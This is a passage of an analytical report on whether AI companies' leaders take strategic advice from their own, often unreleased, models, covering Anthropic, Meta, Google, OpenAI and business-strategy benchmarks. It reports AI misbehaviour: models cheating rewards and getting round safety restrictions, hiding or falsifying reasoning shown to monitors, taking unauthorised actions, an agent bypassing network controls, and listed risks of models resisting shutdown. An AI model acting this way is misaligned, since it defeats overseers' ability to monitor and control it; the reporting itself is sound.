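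Earlier in the year, a doubling had seemed much further off. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, gentic.news reports. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. It guesses that overall progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain would bring a doubling close.

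In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six weeks later, METR's central figure was higher. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

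METR's assessment is good evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. As with the plans that OpenAI moved forward, faster work doesn't show that AI chose what to work on. METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". This supports Anthropic's statement that none of the work it measured has reached AL5, and may also mean that the 26% includes relatively little of the work that matters most.

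Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, which the public can't compare without seeing the material.

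### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files in the United States before offering shares to the public. The public version followed on 26 October. An S-1 deserves more weight than a blog post because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in it.

Mowshowitz, who went through the filing for his newsletter, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop". He equates this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Handing research to Claude is therefore a strategic decision on which Anthropic expects its business to depend, but Anthropic could have made that decision without consulting Claude.

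CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also warns of risks in this plan, including that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". For example, Claude might choose training examples for its successor and consistently favour answers that sound confident over correct ones. The successor would learn the same habit. If Claude had also designed the tests, they might miss the fault for the same reason Claude did. Anthropic's executives would then be approving a product shaped by Claude's small choices.

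Anthropic also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. This would put particular pressure on release decisions. If executives had two weeks to judge a model instead of two months, they would have more reason to rely on a summary of the test reports, which an AI could easily have written, than to read the reports themselves.

A warning in a prospectus doesn't show that the problem has occurred. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks when they go public. CBS News describes risks including models that resist shutdown, cyberattacks, and lawsuits over harm caused by AI, but doesn't mention the risk of Claude giving Anthropic's management bad advice. That omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't mention the risk, because a news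 summary of a 335-page filing could easily have left out a sentence about it.

The prospectus gives more detail about which humans control Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the voting power on most matters that go to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

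These rules determine who can vote or appoint a director, but they don't limit whom or what those people consult. They also give a small group great influence over the biggest decisions. If several founders regularly asked an unreleased Claude for strategic advice, very few other people would need to know.

Amodei has publicly explained one part of the company's strategy. In a 3,800-word essay in September, he called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. According to Anthropic's September post, the evaluators will have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its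 own risk assessment teams have. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the index. An executive's conversation with Claude about whether to slow down would not obviously fall under any of these tasks.

The largest commitments in the filing are for computing power. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports about $450 billion in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. To sign them, management had to estimate how much computing the company would need years ahead, and an estimate 10% too high could leave it paying for some $45 billion of capacity it doesn't use. If Claude helped produce those forecasts, it influenced some of the biggest strategic decisions Anthropic has made. With so much money at stake, management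 had a strong reason to use its best forecasting tools, but that doesn't show whether Claude was one of them.

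## Meta and Google: an assistant for the chief executive, and agents in finance

Among the AI tools described in press reports, the one used closest to the top of an AI company belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. According to the only first-hand account, it looks up information for him. Google's finance agents go further by proposing what to do with money, but the decisions are more routine.

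### Zuckerberg's "CEO agent"

The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 March 2026 that Zuckerberg was building a "CEO agent" to help him do his job (PYMNTS, *Meta’s Zuckerberg Creating a CEO Agent to Help With His Job*, 2026). According to an extract in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, the Journal relied on one person familiar with the project, who said the agent was still in development but was already getting Zuckerberg information faster, for instance by retrieving answers he would typically have to go through layers of people to get. Meta did not immediately respond when Zillman asked for comment for *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (2026).

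If the source is right, Zuckerberg uses AI for retrieval, the first of the four levels. This is more specific than Altman's remark that he talks to ChatGPT about work. Some headlines claim much more, but ProPakistani's *Mark Zuckerberg is Creating an AI CEO to Replace Him* (2026) and TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent to help run Meta*, whose full headline calls the agent a "digital 'co-CEO'", both go on to describe a tool that fetches information. A co-chief executive would have a say in what Meta does. The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) concludes that Zuckerberg isn't trying to build an agent that makes executive decisions on its own. That is a sensible reading of the Journal's report, but the article adds no second source.

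Little new information about the agent seems to have come out since. In September, Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* that Zuckerberg "has been using" it. They describe it in almost the same terms as the Journal did in March, so they may be repeating that report.

A week before their article, Meta had announced Muse, a personal agent for the public that runs on its newest models, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The CEO agent could have been an early version of Muse, since the Journal had said that Zuckerberg wanted everyone to have a personal agent and was starting with himself, but Axios doesn't connect the two. Zuckerberg is also working on a photorealistic avatar of himself. Unlike the CEO agent, which brings him information from employees, the avatar will talk to them on his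 behalf, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Superintelligence*.

We also don't know which model the CEO agent uses. In March it could have been Muse Spark, which Meta didn't release until April, or an older Meta model. It could even have been a competitor's model. A Meta employee built Second Brain, a popular internal tool, on Anthropic's Claude, and told colleagues it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". So we can't assume that an AI developer's executives consult their own company's AI, let alone an unreleased model.

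### When answers bypass the managers

Clubic's *Project OT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that in Meta's own data, changes to the company's code rose by 220% over one year, while changes that users could see rose by only 36%. The chief executive's view of programming at Meta could therefore depend heavily on which figure he is given.

Suppose Zuckerberg had asked whether AI was making his engineers more productive. An agent that found only the first figure would have told him they were changing more than three times as much code. If he had asked his managers, the head of a team facing cuts would have had good reason to mention the second figure. Someone from infrastructure might have added that the new code was making Meta's systems less reliable, a problem infrastructure teams were already reporting in March.

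The managers would have been arguing for their own interests, but Zuckerberg would have heard the disagreement. Ottino and Uzzi, professors at Northwestern University, call this "cognitive friction", the resistance between people who read the same evidence differently. They contrast it with "coordination friction", such as scheduling, approvals and reconciling data, which they are happy for AI to reduce. They worry that an agent that bypasses the layers of staff removes both, along with the colleague who remembers that Meta tried the same thing three years ago. They also warn that an agent that learns from an executive's earlier questions may repeat the executive's own views in a more persuasive form. They offer no evidence that Zuckerberg's agent does this.

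The case for the agent is that managers also filter information. Ottino and Uzzi accept that the higher someone rises, the more filtered the information they receive. If an engineer writes that a product is failing, the team lead may call it "behind schedule" and a vice-president may call it "on track with some risks". An agent that reads the engineer's report could tell Zuckerberg that the product is failing. So it matters a lot whether he uses the agent to replace his managers' reports or to check them.

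The agent also changes who can catch a mistake. A manager who can be blamed for passing on a wrong figure has some reason to check it. The analyst who produces the figure may know that the question rests on a misunderstanding, for example if Meta had recently changed how it counts users. With an agent, the analyst may never hear the question, and any checking depends on Zuckerberg opening the documents behind the answer.

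An agent could, however, leave a better record than a chain of managers, because software can store every question, the files it opened and the answer it gave, while corridor conversations usually go unrecorded. Someone with access to that log could later compare the agent's answers with Zuckerberg's decisions. Meta does not appear to have said whether it keeps such a log or who could read it.

### Agents among Meta's staff

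Other people at Meta have similar tools. The first two rows of the table come from the Journal's report, as quoted by Slashdot. The next two come from the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), and the last comes from *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* (Ticong, 2026).

| Tool or practice | What it does | Level of use |
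|---|---|---|
| Second Brain | Indexes project documents and answers queries about them | Retrieval |
| My Claw | Reads an employee's chat logs and files, and talks to colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf | Retrieval, possibly delegated decision |
| "Agent-assisted analysis" | Helps small teams set their day-to-day priorities, under a plan from October 2025 | Analysis |
| "AI systems" in performance reviews | Support the managers who decide ratings and promotions | Unclear |
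| Agent on an internal forum | Answered an employee's request for help | Recommendation |

Meta's internal message board has a group where employees' agents talk to each other. Meta's staff have at least begun to try what Altman described as still far off at OpenAI. If two agents agree on a meeting time without asking anyone, that is a delegated decision, though a trivial one. The Journal doesn't report what, if anything, the agents decide.

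The forum agent provides the clearest evidence that an AI's advice changed what someone at Meta did. The employee followed its advice and exposed sensitive user and company data to others inside Meta for about two hours. Meta said no user data was mishandled. The decision was tactical, and the employee could have rejected the advice. We probably know about this case because it went wrong. When an employee follows good advice from an AI, it rarely makes the news.

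Meta also gives its staff a reason to use AI whether or not it helps. It counts "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews, and Zillman adds that Meta is reportedly among the companies that rank employees by how many tokens they use. An employee worried about a review might ask an agent for a plan and then ignore it. High usage at Meta is therefore weaker evidence that AI influences decisions than it would be at a company that didn't judge employees on their AI use.

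The reviews themselves may involve AI more directly. Project OT, a reorganisation that Zuckerberg started early in 2026, moved parts of Meta into small "pods" of staff. In one unit, a single senior manager decides the ratings and promotions of 30 to 50 people, with support from human resources and unspecified "AI systems". The people who lead the pods day to day have no formal management authority, and one complained of having no access to the rating tools. A manager who rates 50 people and works closely with few of them has to rely on summaries of their work, and software is an obvious source of those summaries.

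Meta declined to explain the phrase "AI systems" to Paul but said that people make the decisions on ratings and promotions, "not AI". That rules out delegation, but a manager could still accept a rating that the software proposed. Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that it used an internal AI platform to choose whom to lay off and that the layoffs disproportionately affected people with disabilities, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI* (Tangermann, 2026). These claims remain allegations, but the court case could bring out documents that Meta would not otherwise publish.

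Project OT was also a strategic decision, and as far as Reuters could establish, people made it. Zuckerberg and his top lieutenants came up with the plan at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Executives then explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, in two waves. On the night of 19 May, hours before Meta laid off 10% of its employees, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave. Reuters could not determine exactly why. By then staff were in open revolt, and the internal data on agents were disappointing. Veja's *Zuckerberg planejou substituir equipes da Meta por IA, mas projeto fracassou* adds that technical and security incidents had risen by 40% and the time spent fixing them by 70%. Any of this could have changed his mind, whether he learned of it from a manager or from his agent.

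TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg admits progress on Meta's AI agent is falling short of expectations* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told staff on 2 July that the development of agents had not accelerated over the previous four months as he had expected. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, replied on X that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Either way, Zuckerberg was disappointed by agents during roughly the period in which he was reportedly using one as an assistant. His own could still have been useful, because an agent has to be much more reliable to replace an employee than to find a document.

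### Google's finance agents

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' invoices with their contracts, which staff used to do by hand. Van Bui, the head of Google Business Services, told the Journal that "we can review five times more invoices", according to NDTV. *Agentic Finance* (Liu, 2026) says the agent could save $200 million a year in overpayments, but cites only "recent reporting".

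If a supplier charges $120 an hour and the contract allows $100, the agent can flag the difference for someone to resolve, which is analysis. But if nobody checks the invoices that the agent passes before Google pays them, the agent is in effect deciding to pay. Liu writes that the finance team has stayed about the same size, and that people who used to validate invoices now do higher-level auditing and review the AI's work. They presumably see far fewer individual contracts than they used to.

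Google's cash management comes closer to a significant decision. According to Liu, AI helps manage money across thousands of bank accounts and recommends how to invest spare cash, given how much risk Google will accept. A person reviews the recommendation, and then another agent carries out the transaction. For example, the system might find $50 million that Google won't need for three months and propose buying short-term government bonds. If a treasurer approved, the second agent would buy them.

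This is the clearest case of recommendation at either company. A person reviews each proposal before software places the order, so the decision isn't delegated. It would come close to being delegated if the treasurer approved hundreds of proposals a day without reading them. Choosing bonds is tactical, while deciding how much risk to accept is closer to strategy, and Liu treats that risk level as an input to the system.

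Business Report's summary of the Journal's article also mentions "decision-support tasks" at Google, which could mean anything from making a chart to recommending a decision. Neither summary describes Google's leaders asking a model which products to build or how many data centres to pay for.

These accounts also don't establish that the finance agents run on unreleased models. Google calls itself "customer zero", meaning it tests its AI tools internally before offering them to customers, but the phrase refers to tools, not models. It is also a sales pitch, since a $200 million saving at Google is a good advertisement when selling the same agent to other companies.

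### Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta and Google are a poor guide to Microsoft, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. Nadella's remark that he thinks with AI is some evidence about Microsoft. The biased instruction in Grok doesn't show whether Musk relies on xAI's models.

There is slight evidence of similar practices in Asia. Paul reports that Meta executives travelled there in 2025 and admired how startups in the region had built their organisational charts around AI. Paul doesn't name the startups, which may not be Chinese or develop their own models, so we can't tell from the report how DeepSeek or Alibaba makes decisions.

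Leaders at these companies may consult their models, but we shouldn't assume that they do. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% didn't use it at all. People who run AI companies are probably keener on AI than the leaders surveyed.

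## How far the companies' own models run ahead of the public ones

None of the office and finance tools described so far clearly runs on an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI do have such models, though, and the dates they have published show roughly how long their staff had three of them before outsiders did. The table counts each lead from the earliest documented use inside the company. Staff may have used each model sooner, so every lead is a lower bound.

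| Model | Earliest documented internal use | Limited release | General release | Lead, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 6 weeks over partner organisations, longer over the public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | The following week | Nearly 5 weeks over the first customers, 5 to 6 weeks over the rest |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026, or possibly 28 August | None by 24 November | None by 24 November | 12 weeks by 24 November, and still growing |

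The dates for Mythos Preview are the firmest, because they come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review before widespread internal use. On 7 April it announced that it would offer the model only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity, and not to the general public.

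Roughly 50 partners, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Google, had access, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*. Anthropic's terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, so Google could use Mythos Preview to look for security holes in its software but was not supposed to plan a product launch with it. For business advice, Anthropic's lead therefore lasted beyond April, until some company released another model that was as good, and that date is a matter of judgement. However, Anthropic's staff started with an early version, which may have been weaker than the one the partners received.

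A passage of the system card, reproduced in a post titled *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, says Anthropic used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than with earlier models. This is direct evidence that the company used an unreleased model heavily, but the passage is about how reliably the model carries out tasks that people set, not about advice to management.

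It is harder to tell how long OpenAI had Astra before the public did. Willison's blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), dated 1 August, quotes OpenAI as saying it set "an internal version of Astra" to work on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The researchers must have had the model before that date, since they already had the proofs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September for a limited set of organisations. By the following week, OpenAI was offering it in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API.

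Most OpenAI employees probably had a shorter lead than the people working on those proofs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company first restricted Astra's deployment, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. If the finance department got the model in mid-August, it was about three weeks ahead of the public.

The third model is the one behind the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI first described it on 8 September, as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed around 10,000 agents on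 28 August. On either date, OpenAI was using a stronger model before its first customers got Astra, so Astra's launch did not bring the public level with OpenAI's staff, as it was supposed to.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from this model, covering 372 families of results. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly, but the model was still unreleased seven weeks later.

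These leads are all shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself, but a lead in weeks doesn't measure how much better the private model is. If models now improve twice as fast as they used to, a six-week lead is as large as a twelve-week lead used to be. Outsiders have little evidence of the difference beyond words such as "significantly". They can check the proofs, but these show only strength in mathematics, and a company can choose which results to publish. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say in August how many problems Astra had failed on. It did publish statistics on attempted problems in October, which makes the later results better evidence.

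### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills' story for Axios gives the most detailed account of how staff at both companies see the gap. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think researchers will find a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

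The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using rewards. As models improve, they get better at earning the rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Second, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version for the people monitoring them. This makes tests of those models less reliable, because researchers judge a model's safety partly by its written reasoning.

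These problems are behind the debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also describes a middle course, in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders use them through products for business, science or mathematics. A customer might then be able to have the best model check a proof but not ask it how to respond to a competitor, while the company's own executives could ask it anything.

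Neither company told Mills that it would keep its models private. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to do more security work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers also warn of risks in testing and using these systems internally.

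The story has two dozen sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's complaint. But Mills doesn't publish test records or independent measurements of the models, so readers can't tell how large the gap is or how often the models misbehaved. Employees alarmed by their company's models are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think things are going well. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the story includes no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits before safety.

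The story also contains nothing about business decisions. Its examples of what unreleased models have done are mathematical proofs and security incidents. Some employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. The employees were talking about safety, but their remark doesn't fit well with the idea that executives spend their days consulting the newest model.

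### Would a company keep its best model for itself?

A company with a better model than its rivals can sell access to it or use it to build things the rivals can't. Suppose the company's model can produce a good accounting program in a month, and the best public model would take a year. If the company sells access, any software company can have its own program in a month. If it keeps the model private, it has most of a year to sell accounting software without that competition.

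Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July, argues that whether to sell a model or hold it back depends on how far ahead the developer is. It says that one or two companies with a long lead should sell their models at a high markup. If several companies are level, models become cheap and the money is in products built on them. A company with a narrow lead, which is how the article described OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to hold back its strongest model and get its products to market first. Sottiaux says Astra let OpenAI move plans forward, which is an example of this advantage.

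Safety gives companies another reason to withhold models. Anthropic says it kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, did not require this, so the decision was up to the company's executives.

Companies may also hold models back because they lack computing power, since a model used by a few thousand employees needs far less of it than one with millions of customers. In April, Big Technology asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for this shortage. It had no evidence that it was, and safety and scarcity could both be reasons. But the shortage is real, since OpenAI gave it as the reason for cancelling Sora.

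The case against keeping models private is mostly financial. Big Technology acknowledges that it would probably destroy the revenue a developer earns from selling access to its models, which would be awkward for a company trying to go public. Anthropic has since listed its shares and must pay for its cloud agreements. A private model could recover part of the lost revenue through better products, but those take time to build and sell, whereas customers already pay for access.

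Competition also weakens the case for keeping a model private. Big Technology expects five, six or seven companies at the frontier. If one of them withholds a model for a year and another releases an equally good one after three months, the first has given up a year of sales for three months of advantage. This is a reason to keep the private period short, but not necessarily to eliminate it.

In an interview that July, Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models in-house. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, calling concentrated power over AI terrifying. OpenAI sells access to its models, so Altman had a commercial reason to say this regardless, but the company did release Astra about five weeks later.

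The record so far suggests that companies are more likely to delay releasing their models than to keep them secret permanently, but delay alone may be enough to keep a company continually ahead. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes staff running an internal model on research mathematics in February. The company announced a result from another internal model in May, had Astra by August, and had something better by early September. Even if OpenAI eventually released all of these, its staff would still always have a model that nobody else had.

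### When companies restrict their own use

A company may have a model that not all of its staff can use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, the same one that produced the May result. During limited internal use, the model took actions that its users had not authorised and that OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing this account.

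A security incident in July led to wider restrictions. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later said that the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused some training for two weeks and did not restart the largest paused run until 28 August. Companies sometimes go without their newest models even when they have a strong commercial reason to use them.

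OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models after a training agent got past network controls on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision to shelve the public release doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff went on using the model.

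These restrictions mostly affect agents. In July and September OpenAI paused models that could use tools, and its internal monitoring of Astra also covers tool use. The pauses would have interrupted many delegated tactical decisions, because an agent that can't run code can't choose and run the next experiment. But they would not necessarily have stopped an executive from pasting two budgets into a plain chat window and asking which was better. The September pause is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders went without advice from their best model that month.

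Access to stronger internal models is not evidence that the companies took strategic advice from them. The known uses of these unreleased models are in mathematics, programming, security and the training of other models. OpenAI told reporters, for instance, that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. In early September, OpenAI's executives could have asked a model stronger than any their competitors could buy what the company should do next, but nobody has reported that they did.

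## Are the models good enough to be worth asking?

Executives would have little reason to ask models for strategic advice if the advice were poor. The experiments suggest that models are already very good at some parts of a strategic decision, such as predicting which of two products will raise more money, and much worse at others, such as detecting that a plan has failed.

A model can be worth asking even if it is no better than the executives. At OpenAI's price for Astra's output, a thousand-token page of advice costs about five cents, so a model that catches one bad assumption a year would easily pay for itself. The advice has to be much better for the company to follow it without checking.

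### Predicting events

Most strategic decisions depend on forecasts, and the evidence for AI is strongest in forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants in the contest predict events such as whether an American state or EU country will restrict data-centre development. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

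In February, Metaculus (2026), the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, said that AI models were not yet better than its professional forecasters but might overtake them by mid-2027. The Cup is not enough to show whether they already have. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Luck also affects the result of a single contest, and when many AI systems enter, it is more likely that one will do well by chance.

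Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July the institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, meaning it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the two groups' results.

Startups built most of the leading systems by adding data and software to language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that the ordinary models are only about six months behind these specialised systems. An AI company could presumably build a similar system on top of a model it hasn't released.

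Executives mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as "If we launch in November instead of December, how much more will we sell?" AI systems have a weaker record on these than on normal tournament questions, such as "Will our rival launch a model before December?" When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

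Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a manager who wants to know what an action will cause. Suppose products launched early usually sell well, but mainly because companies launch early when they know the product is good. A model could correctly predict high sales for early launches, but the manager would be wrong to conclude that launching a weak product earlier would help it sell.

Some organisations already pay for these forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British startup, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government. If outside customers find such forecasts useful, it would be odd if AI companies never tried them for their own plans.

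### Picking the better venture

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts that are closer to business strategy. They asked models and people which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so neither could look up the answer, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

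The models and the people all judged the projects from anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers worked through the same 870 comparisons, three at a time. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without AI.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and most of the GPT-5 models scored about 0.7. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst scored 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

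These models were all public in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, because there were only 30 projects. The managers also did much better when judged by how much their top five picks raised, which investors may care about more. Those picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. By this measure, the crowd of managers was about as good as many of the leading models. The managers identified the big successes and made most of their mistakes among the mediocre projects.

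Csaszar and colleagues also combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's. The combined ranking scored 0.67, which was worse than Gemini alone, and they warn that adding human judgement to a better model can make its predictions worse. But the combined ranking was still better than the investor's own, which scored 0.45. That is a good reason for executives to ask a model, even if they intend to keep making the decisions.

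A company's own model may not be its best adviser. The Claude models ranked near the bottom among the language models in this test, so an Anthropic executive choosing between similar projects in late 2025 might have gotten better advice from Gemini.

The experiment covers only the analysis level of use, because other people had already come up with the options. One of the GPT-5 models wrote the summaries. They gave everyone the same information, but perhaps in a form that suits a language model better than an investor, who would normally want to question the founders. The projects' success also depended on the public, whereas the success of a new AI product depends partly on how well the company builds it and how its rivals respond, two factors that Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge their test leaves out.

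### Managing a company over several years

Models did less well when they had to make a series of connected decisions. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school exercise in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery initially brings in about 80% of revenue, but its market will decline. A newer technology could replace it, but only after several years of investment that produces little at first. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two.

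The researchers changed the names in the exercise so that models couldn't recall published solutions. They compared the models with 249 MBA students on their first attempt. The combined score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology.

Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which were newer and did better on most other tests, fell below it. GPT-5, for example, made good profits from the old battery but stopped research on the new one, citing "long lead times" and a poor fit with current demand.

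AI companies face much the same choice when they divide computing power between improving the current model and trying a different approach. An adviser with GPT-5's habits would tell them to keep putting it into the current model. A company that followed this advice would probably see good results for a while, but a competitor could be years ahead by the time the advice looked wrong.

Whether GPT-5 did badly is arguable, since nobody had told the models which goal mattered most. A shareholder who wanted cash within eight years might have been happy with its choices. Allen and McDonald also tried a prompt that emphasised the emerging technology. GPT-5 did slightly better, but o3-mini did much worse, spending so heavily on the new technology that the simulation fired it for losing money. So a small change in how an executive words a question could produce very different advice.

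The students are an imperfect comparison too, because their course had covered exactly this kind of problem and they did the exercise unsupervised. The comparison between models is more reliable, and it shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at strategy. A company's unreleased model may therefore be excellent at mathematics without being better at strategy than its released models.

An older experiment found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o play a simulation of the American car industry alongside 344 students and bank managers. GPT-4o did better than the people on key business figures but did badly when market shocks hit, according to heise online's *AI as boss*.

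#### When people take the advice

In those simulations, the model made the decisions. Allen and McDonald summarise a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that tested how people perform with a model's help. The model was GPT-4, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On many tasks, it raised the quality of the consultants' work by more than 40%. But on a business case that required making sense of messy data about a particular firm, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation.

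Their write-ups still scored higher for quality. A board reading them might have been more impressed by the wrong answer. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but they also write better, so a well-argued memo is still poor evidence that its recommendation is right.

Early studies often judged models by whether they agreed with experts. Allen and McDonald report that in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier study by Csaszar and other co-authors, GPT-3.5's ratings of startup pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with expert judges' ratings. That showed the model could imitate expert opinion, but not that the opinion was correct. The Kickstarter test gives reason to doubt expert opinion, since one of its three trained investors did barely better than chance.

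### Running a shop

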